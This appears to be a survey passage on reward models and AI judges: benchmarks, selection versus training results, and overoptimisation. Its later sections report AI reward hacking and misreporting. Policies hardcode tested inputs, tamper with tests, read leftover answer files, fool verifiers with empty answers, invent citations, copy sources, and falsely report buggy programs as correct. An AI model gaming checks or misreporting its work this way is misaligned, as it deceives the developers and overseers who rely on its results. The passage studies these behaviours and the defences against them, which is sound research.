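| PPE preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are about equally accurate as judges. But when Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B, even though its reward rose steadily in both runs. Two judges are too few to prove that a judge's bad reasons caused the decline, but one would expect this result if the policy had learned to exploit superficial features.

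Rewarding a judge only for reaching the right verdict, a popular method used by J1 and RLLM, can also increase spurious correctness. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs hardly changed (87.9% to 88.1%), but its spurious correctness rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. When they also required the explanation to pass the check, accuracy rose to 92.0% and spurious correctness fell to 14.6%. However, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts showed little change in spurious correctness.

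I would trust the comparison between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B more than the absolute rates. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and did the checking, and it also got the best result of any judge, with 1.7% spurious correctness on RewardBench 2. For two of the three datasets, it wrote the reference explanations after seeing which response was supposed to win. A judge's written explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict. The method cannot test scalar reward models, which give no explanations, so developers have to rely on controlled comparisons like RM-Bench's for those.

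### Does any test cover everything?

The table sorts the main tests by four uses of a reward model. "General reasoning" means knowledge and argument in subjects other than mathematics and code. The table leaves out ReWordBench because it varies the wording of the input, not the kind of task. Two tests in the table have not come up yet. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can rank long research reports, and *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of agents that operate computers.

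| Test | Preferences | Checkable answers | General reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety | Mathematics, code | No | No |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus, safety | Mathematics, precise instructions | Factuality only | No |
| RM-Bench | Chat, safety | Mathematics, code | No | No |
| RMB | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Not its focus | Not its focus | No |
| PPE | Human choices | Mathematics, code, instructions | Science, general knowledge | No |
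| JudgeBench | No | Mathematics, code | Knowledge, logic | No |
| RMGAP | Style suited to the prompt | No | No | No |
| Personalized RewardBench | One user's needs | No | No | No |
| Principia VerifyBench | No | Mathematical objects | No | No |
| *DeepResearch RewardBench* | Research reports | No | Partly | Final report only |
| Plan-RewardBench, AgentRewardBench, CUARewardBench, *OSReward* | No | No | No | Yes |

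None of these suites tests the same models on all four uses. PPE comes closest, with three. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports results for one model on five suites, but none of them includes agents. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, but leaves agents to future work, as do Chen and colleagues.

Some reward models appear in several papers, which allows a partial comparison. The Plan-RewardBench scores come from Wang and colleagues' study of agent trajectories, the RMGAP score from Zhou and Li, and the rest from Chen and colleagues. IF-RewardBench tests how well a model ranks responses to detailed instructions, using Kendall's τ (0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect one).

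| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 70.1 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| RMGAP (best of four) | 46.6 | – | – |
| IF-RewardBench (Kendall's τ) | 0.13 | – | 0.07 |
| Plan-RewardBench (agents) | – | 69.2 | 66.5 |

INF-ORM scores six points higher than RRM-32B on RewardBench 2, ten points lower on RM-Bench, and about three points higher on agent trajectories. Skywork's model scores highest of the three on every general test it was given, but its τ on detailed instructions is 0.13, which means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM reached 0.52 on the same test, or about 76%. A high score on a general test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform in uses the test doesn't cover.

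To settle whether one reward model can serve all three uses, a test suite would have to keep the same weights and the same format throughout. RRM-32B scored 88.5% or 70.1% on the same benchmark, depending on how many wrong responses the test included. How ties are counted can matter as much. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, VisionReward ranks seventh if ties count as errors and second if they are left out.

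Tests should also control the evidence that the evaluator receives. Skill-RM's score on JudgeBench rose from 82.1 to 89.7 when it received criteria written for each example. A judge given reference answers for mathematics but only a transcript for agent tasks would look worse at judging agents than it is. A fair suite would test each use with and without the extra evidence. It would also draw its responses from one set of policies, so that a reward model's bias toward text from its own base model affects every use equally.

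Such a suite would also have to report error rates separately for each use. *OSReward* describes about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for training. Its best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, just missed that standard at 89.7%. Whether 90% is enough depends on how often the policy succeeds, so one standard cannot suit every use.

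## Do good test scores lead to good training results?

Testing a reward model takes far less compute than training with it. Malik and colleagues could run RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 8 minutes, while each of their reinforcement learning runs used 16 GPUs for two days. Developers choosing among dozens of reward models therefore rely on test scores. Malik and colleagues checked whether the scores predict results in the two main uses of a reward model, selecting responses and training a policy, and found that the answer differed greatly between the two.

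In the RewardBench 2 selection experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. The average quality of each model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Scores on the Factuality domain were the best predictor overall, and scores on Mathematics predicted the results in mathematics and code especially well.

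The correlation may be lower for today's policies. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the 16 responses with stronger models, but more of the responses were then correct, so the choice among them mattered less and the results were less informative.

The training experiments used 17 reward models to improve the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks at the start. A version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. The table covers 14 of the 17 reward models.

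| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 selection | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on the prompts used in PPO | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Nine of the reward models that matched the policy scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Training results were flat across that range, with all nine doing about as well as DPO, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The other three matching reward models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and the policies trained with them reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting low-scoring reward models but of little use for choosing between decent ones.

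Of the 14 reward models in the table, the three based on Llama were the best at selection but gave the worst training results. Training with the one that had the highest benchmark score, 72.9, brought the policy to only 54.5, barely above its starting point. Across all 14, benchmark scores and training results have a correlation of about −0.7. This correlation mostly reflects which reward models the researchers happened to include, since the mismatched ones were also among the highest scorers, but it shows that choosing a reward model by its leaderboard rank can lead to very poor training results.

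The mismatch was also small by ordinary standards. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, and all 17 reward models split text into tokens the same way as the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same gap with a weaker KL penalty. They did not establish its cause, but differences in reward variance could contribute, as could reward models' slight bias towards text from their own base model. Three Llama-based reward models and one policy are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

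### Why selection is easier than training

In selection, a reward model scores a fixed set of responses once, so a mistaken score affects only one answer. In training, the policy learns from the mistaken score and produces more responses of the kind that earned it. The reward model then scores those too, and the responses gradually move away from the kind it was tested on.

Selection also depends only on the highest score, whereas training uses all of them. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and two judges score them:

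| Attempt | Judge X: score | Judge X: GRPO advantage | Judge Y: score | Judge Y: GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.88 |
| 2, correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.69 |
| 3, wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| 4, wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.24 |

Both judges select attempt 1, so they are equally good at best-of-4. But training with Judge Y would encourage both wrong attempts and strongly discourage a correct one.

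Ranking accuracy would reveal the difference between these two judges, but it has a weakness of its own, because it treats every ranking error as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the harm depends on how often the policy produces the responses in question. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt. In the simplest case, training changes the policy's inclination towards a response y (its logit, from which the policy computes the probability) at the rate

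π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the current probability of the response and r(y) is its reward. Suppose a policy writes a bad essay 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. The rate for the mediocre essay is 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, and the rate for the excellent essay is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008. The policy therefore moves towards mediocre essays first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall near such responses for an arbitrarily long time.

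Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre essay 0. It then scores mediocre and bad essays the same, so its ranking accuracy falls. But the average reward is now 0.01, and only the excellent essay has a positive rate, so the policy moves directly toward it. Some other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the policy hardly ever produces, make almost no difference to training.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually correlated better with training results than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. If they are right, no single score can measure a reward model's quality for every policy, because an error that is harmless when training one policy can ruin the training of another.

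### Judges trained on other models' responses

The RLLM experiments test in a more controlled way how well a judge has to fit the policy it scores. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares three judges trained from Qwen3-32B to judge mathematics, using the same recipe. They differed only in the source of the responses they judged during training. Each then served as the reward model for the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B.

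| Judge | Policy's average on five competitions |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B with a prompt and no special training | 41.9 |
| Trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.1 |
| Trained on responses from Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| Trained on responses from the policy itself | 43.4 |

Higher test accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. All three trained judges became more accurate on new responses from the model whose responses they were trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's own responses produced a better policy than the untrained judge. The two trained on other models' responses did slightly worse than the untrained judge. Meta attributes this to their failure to generalise to a different distribution of responses.

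The on-policy judge leads the Llama-trained one by only 2.3 points, and all of that lead comes from two of the five competitions. On the other three, the two policies are within a point of each other. It is therefore safer to conclude that training on other models' responses brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

### Two verifiers for software agents

Software engineering is a useful setting for comparing selection with training, because unit tests provide a second source of reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built verifiers that read an agent's full trajectory and its final code change without running the code. The score is the verifier's confidence in answering "yes" to whether the agent resolved the issue.

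Two early versions of the verifier, A and B, were almost equally good at choosing among an agent's attempts. A raised the share of issues resolved by 4.7 points, and B raised it by 4.5. But when they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed.

Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to two measures that selection does not use. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, so it was better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. A low AUC means many pairs of attempts push the policy in the wrong direction, and poor calibration makes the size of the reward misleading.

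The argument about AUC is more convincing than the one about calibration. Shum and colleagues derive the effect of calibration for a basic algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw score, but their experiments used GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. Adding 0.2 to every score on one task would worsen the calibration but leave those comparisons unchanged. Poor calibration may be a sign of a badly trained verifier more than a cause of the collapse. Verifier B learned only from another company's model and one collection of tasks, with four failures for every success. Verifier A learned from several models and collections, with two successes for every failure. With only two verifiers to compare, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

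*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate. The correlation is imperfect, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Developers who want to know a model's calibration therefore have to measure it separately from accuracy.

The final SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 trajectories. Shum and colleagues combined its score, which lies between 0 and 1, with the result of the unit tests:

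- If the tests pass, the reward is 1 + score.
- If the agent finishes but the tests fail, the reward is the score alone.
- If the agent does not finish, the reward is score − 0.5.

Under this formula, an attempt that fails the tests can never get a higher reward than one that passes. SWE-RM mainly ranks attempts with the same test result, which a pass/fail reward cannot do. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the combined reward resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on test results alone.

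A SWE-bench Verified score such as 54.8% is now weak evidence of an agent's ability, because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty and models have seen some of its problems in training. The comparison between the two policies is still informative, because both were run on the same tests. The combined reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks.

| Source of reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
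|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The gain came from combining SWE-RM with tests. With SWE-RM alone, the policy improved faster at first than with tests alone, where progress levelled off early, but it later improved less than with the combined reward. SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these four benchmarks, which is still useful for projects that have no good tests. The poorly calibrated verifier was again comparable at selection, but training with it gave much worse results on every benchmark.

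### More accurate judges, worse policies

The gap between test scores and training results also appears in creative writing, where no program can check the result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as the measure of quality. They then trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, some by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing, and others by supervised training to name the better story immediately.

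The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the immediate judges did at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three direct comparisons.

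More training could also make a judge worse as a source of reward. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version saved after 300 steps was more accurate on the test stories than the one saved after 250 steps (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier version trained the better policy.

These results do not show that people would prefer the stories from the higher-rated policies. The reference judge also gives immediate verdicts and comes from the same Qwen family, so it may share quirks with the judges that did well. A different model preferred the policies trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with an immediate judge had the same opening line. However, closer agreement with the reference judge on human stories did not lead to policies that it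 rated more highly, and this reversal is not simply due to a change in standards, because the same judge supplied both the test labels and the final ratings.

Some tests may predict training results better than accuracy does. Lai and colleagues checked judges' explanations as well as their verdicts, and compared several judges with the policies they trained. On the HelpSteer3 preferences, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.37, while a score that also counted the explanation correlated at 0.95. This comparison somewhat favors the new score, because all the judges had an accuracy between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench predicts the results of both best-of-N and PPO better than other benchmarks do. Neither result covers agents, for which failed training runs are the most expensive.

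### One judge for many policies

The RLLM judge worked best after training on the policy's own responses, and the reward models in RewardBench 2 worked best when they came from the same lineage as the policy. A reward model shared by many policies cannot be fitted to each of them in this way unless its developer makes separate versions, which would no longer share weights.

The gain lost to this compromise varies a lot between experiments. In RLLM, the fitted judge improved the policy by 8.2 points and the untrained one by 6.7, about four-fifths as much. In the PPO experiments, the matched reward models improved the policy by about 6 points and the Llama-based ones by 0.4 to 2.3, so the mismatch removed most of the gain. The RLLM judge was a reasoning model far larger than its policy, while the Llama-based reward models were scalar models of the same size as the policy they trained. A strong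 generative judge may therefore be easier to share, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

There is also direct evidence that reward models can work for policies that did not generate their training data. SWE-RM's training data came from two Qwen3-Coder models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but it provided rewards for training a policy based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. That policy is closely related to the two Qwen3-Coder models, so this is transfer within a model family. SWE-RM also improved selection among attempts by a separate agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, which resolved 48.8% of issues with SWE-RM and 44.6% with the next best verifier.

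Shum and colleagues' study of training data suggests how a developer could build one judge for many policies. They trained verifiers on attempts by the agent under test, by another model, or by both, and tested them on two agents.

| Training data | AUC, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | AUC, Qwen3-Coder-Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own attempts | 0.785 | 0.727 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
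| Another model's attempts | 0.778 | 0.728 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| A mixture | 0.804 | 0.751 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

The mixture gave the best AUC for both agents, and data from the agent itself had almost no advantage over data from another model. This conflicts with the RLLM result, but Shum and colleagues did not use these verifiers to train policies. RLLM's off-policy judges also looked good before they were used in training, but not afterwards.

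The same limitation applies to *MASPRM* (2025), which used a process reward model to guide search by groups of agents that solve problems together, with the agents' weights fixed. The reward model learned from attempts by a small Qwen model and then guided Llama agents without retraining. It improved their results by 8.7 to 13.0 points compared with a search guided by the agents' own probabilities. A version trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another kept a little over half of the gain that training on the second dataset would have brought.

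The strongest counter-evidence from training comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). In its experiments, policies trained on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved in mathematics and code nearly as much as policies trained on mathematics with a verifier. Improvement on open-ended tasks needed a reward model, because policies trained with a verifier stopped improving early. The findings held across several reward models, policy sizes and model families, which would be surprising if every policy needed its own judge.

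These experiments used Skywork's public reward models, yet in the RLLM experiments a Skywork reward model improved the policy by less than a point. The policies' different starting points probably explain much of the difference. *Where and What to Reward?* examines what reinforcement learning can bring out of base models, which have a lot of easy improvement left. The RLLM policy had already been through extensive post-training, so further progress depended on telling good solutions from ones that only looked plausible. If so, a shared reward model would be most useful early in post-training, and a fitted judge would matter more as the policy gets stronger.

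A judge fitted to a policy becomes less well matched to that policy as training changes it. RLLM's best judge learned only from responses that the policy wrote before training, then scored the changing policy's responses for up to 1,000 steps. It remained useful, so a judge can still work when the responses it scores differ somewhat from those it learned from. None of these experiments measured how large that difference can become before the judge stops being useful, and none used one set of judge weights to train agents from several model families. Until someone runs those tests, a developer who wants to share a judge has to try it in a short training run with each new policy.

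## What happens when a model learns to exploit its reward model?

Early in training, most changes that raise a policy's score also improve its responses. As the easy improvements run out, more of the changes exploit the reward model's mistakes, and eventually the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and the behaviour the policy learns is called reward hacking. A short trial run can miss the problem because it appears only later in training.

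### How far a policy can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the fall begins. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they let InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure true reward. True reward turned out to depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model:

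best-of-N: true reward = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b · log d)

The starting model's true reward is zero. The constant a describes how fast the policy improves at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both constants differ between the two methods.

For best-of-N, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Best-of-N reaches that distance when N is about 1,400, so with these values few developers would sample enough responses to pass the peak.

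For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, that is about 4.5.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

At d = 12 the policy is hardly better than when it started, but its score from the smaller reward model has kept rising, roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised true reward and reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on their settings. True reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly encouraging for sharing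 a reward model among policies of different sizes, but they compared only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If half of the variation in scores is normally distributed noise, each extra point of score still brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward rises more slowly but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies moving outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that range, and the reward model keeps rewarding length where longer answers are no longer better.

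*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve shape in methods that, like DPO, use no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation in these experiments and may have made it worse.

The original study gave no formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

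√(min(log M, K))

Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fit this closely. A policy that moves much further than log M gains nothing more and risks overoptimisation. Extra data helps little because of the logarithm, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

The shape is less certain for generative judges. Raychev and colleagues plotted the ratings of their story-writing policies against KL divergence but caution that the plot is not a fitted scaling law.

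### What exploitation looks like

In chat, policies mostly exploit a judge's preferences about how an answer looks. Gao and colleagues saw policies trained in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Newer judges differ in their length preferences. Soumik tested five in *Judging the Judges* and found that three preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. All five had a style bias, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, which was usually much larger than their bias about the order of the answers.

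A policy can also exploit a reward model by adding citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model scored a post-trained model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This preference almost disappeared when the number of citations was held fixed. How plausible the citations looked hardly affected the scores, so a policy could score higher by inventing references.

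A model can learn to flatter when its reward favours agreement over truth. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes an environment built to have this fault, in which some multiple-choice questions come with a hint and the policy is rewarded for giving the hinted answer even if it is wrong. A second score, which the policy never receives, tracks the correct answer, and the gap between the two scores measures how far the policy has learned to follow the hint. The signs are different in creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), stories from a policy trained on a judge's rubric scores became more repetitive, and some contained stray foreign text.

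These chat responses are still answers, but learned verifiers can reward responses that contain no answer at all. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that language models used as verifiers often accept a lone punctuation mark, or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, even when they have the reference answer. A policy trained against such a verifier can learn to produce these responses and stop solving problems altogether.

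Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges with 14 kinds of empty answer on 471 mathematics problems. One judge accepted one kind 90% of the time, while another, xVerify, accepted none on more than 0.4% of problems. They also tested the verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned. The policy trained with it had collapsed into nonsense. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's accuracy on real attempts from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it had also raised its acceptance of two kinds of empty answer from 13% and 37% of problems to more than 60% each.

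A policy can exploit only the weaknesses it finds. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the policy produces each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. For example, if a policy writes 256 responses per training step, 4% are of one kind, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy earns about six undeserved rewards per step. A kind that makes up 1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time earns it about two. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. In only six of them did that kind also have the highest acceptance rate.

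Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When a response to one of these problems gets an undeserved reward, it is often the only response rewarded in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. This is awkward for developers because strong policies most need training on hard problems.

However, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy originally wrote such answers in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to write them more often. Their results are good evidence about which weakness a policy exploits first, but not about how often exploitation begins without such fine-tuning.

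When unit tests provide the reward, a policy can write special cases for the tested inputs. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list could check for the lists used in the tests and return stored answers. A policy can also tamper with the tests or look for the solution in its environment. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter version of them. All three conditions matter, because a program can contain a trick that never runs and still solve the task.

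*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes an audit of the largest model's 500 passing attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work on the command line. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the attempts and flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as hacks. In eight, the agent had read the expected answer in files left over from building the task, and in another five it had copied the fix from a public code repository. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. The flagged attempts came from only 10 of the 89 tasks.

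False reports by agents are harder to find. As in the example of the €80 refund, the only fault may be a false sentence that no check covers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes experiments in which a model reports whether a program contains a bug. In one run, an honest report earned about 20% less reward on average than a bluff, and within 20 training steps the model stopped reporting bugs and called every program correct. In another run, honesty earned twice as much as bluffing, and the model still identified about three-quarters of the faulty programs at the end of training. An audit for cheating could miss false reports, because an agent that falsely claims success may not have tampered with anything. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, records false claims and tampering separately.

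The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had mainly tried to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Training against a checker does not always make a model seek high scores in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR, using a method from Apollo Research and OpenAI for detecting models that try to satisfy their grader. vigji did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had reported.

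### Copying that looks faithful

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Developers often rate the answers with a judge that has no reference answer and checks, among other things, whether the retrieved text supports the response. Sentences copied from that text automatically pass this check, even if they do not answer the question.

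In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies to satisfy such criteria. Instead of the judges themselves, the training used formulas that take little compute and imitate what these judges score, based on the words in the answer. The policies learned to copy text. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, policies trained with the standard version of this method averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model. A reference-free judge would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. Among 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

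The accuracy figures count only answers that a policy states itself, so a response containing only copied sentences scores zero. When a policy stated its answer before copying, the answer still counted and the copied text only added clutter. Much of the fall to 0.21 therefore seems to come from policies that stopped answering rather than learned wrong answers. Another trick, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy.

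In Nagori's controlled comparison with six matched seeds, adding a format penalty, a common defense against gaming, made the copying worse. The rate of verbatim copying was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone, the other measure tested. The penalty has a maximum, and once every response in a group incurs it, GRPO subtracts it as part of the group average, so it no longer affects training. That could explain why the penalty failed to stop the copying, but not why copying increased.

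The usual evaluation also hid part of the damage. RAGAS, a popular toolkit, returned no faithfulness score for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. The average excluded these unscored answers, so a developer who looked only at the average would not notice they were missing.

The copying recurred in three model families and on a general-domain benchmark. It also occurred every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation cannot explain it. But because the rewards were word formulas, the study doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to copy if it were trained on a real judge's scores.

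*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found much the same in a separate experiment, which rewarded answers for faithfulness to their sources. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on questions with known answers.

| Policy | Reward | Words per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 74 | 45.5 |
| After GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 27.6 |
| After GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 20.2 |

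The penalty reduced the copied share of the answers from 38.8% to 11.8%, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and its accuracy fell even further. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and had less content.

### Defences and their evidence

Blocking a single exploit rarely helps for long. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the kind of empty answer that a policy had exploited, this delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, and then a different kind appeared. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of penalties and adds one for each new exploit that the list doesn't already cover. This suits policies that switch from one exploit to another, but the system can add a penalty only after an exploit has appeared.

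Adversarial training examples work better against the crudest exploits. Zhao and colleagues made a verifier more robust by training it on truncated responses labelled as wrong. xVerify had near-zero error rates, so a small judge can reject almost every known kind of empty answer. Neither result guarantees protection against undiscovered exploits.

To exploit an ensemble, a policy must find responses that several reward models all overrate. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, but language-model judges make many of the same ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three leading judges from different model families to check training instead of to provide the reward. The panel reviews a policy trained against a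 single verifier and reveals where that verifier gave undeserved credit. It also showed that even strong verifiers that followed the rubric favoured responses that judges without the rubric rated worse overall, a problem that better verifiers cannot fix.

Retraining the judge on the policy's new outputs addresses the main cause of the fall, which is that the policy has left the judge's training data behind. Suppose a trainer divides a run into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

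k × (d/k) × (a − b · log(d/k)) = d(a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

In the reinforcement learning example, true reward at d = 8 was 1.35. Two stages would add 0.4 × 8 × log 2, or about 2.2, so a policy that was past its peak would still be improving. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It assumes that a and b stay the same after each retraining, and it cannot hold for very large k.

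Having the judge write out its reasoning offers less protection than one might expect. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, the same fault that Lai and colleagues measured. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, both judges derived from a reasoning model were exploitable, but xVerify, which is trained only to classify answers, was not. Reasoning seems to help mainly if developers also check it when they train the judge.

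Occasional exact checks have the best evidence behind them, at least where such checks exist. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, even infrequent checks got policies past a plateau, though preventing a collapse took far more of them. Exact checks can also detect exploitation without contributing to the reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies trained against weakened verifiers for 150 steps while an exact verifier scored every output. Three of the weaknesses produced distinct faults, such as explanations that listed eight factors when only three mattered. The scores used for training revealed none of these faults.

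Developers of coding agents combine several defences. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers tested each submission in a separate environment, so that an agent's changes to its own environment could not carry over. They also removed project history that could reveal the solution. A second judge then examined submissions that passed the tests, and any it classified as hacks earned zero reward.

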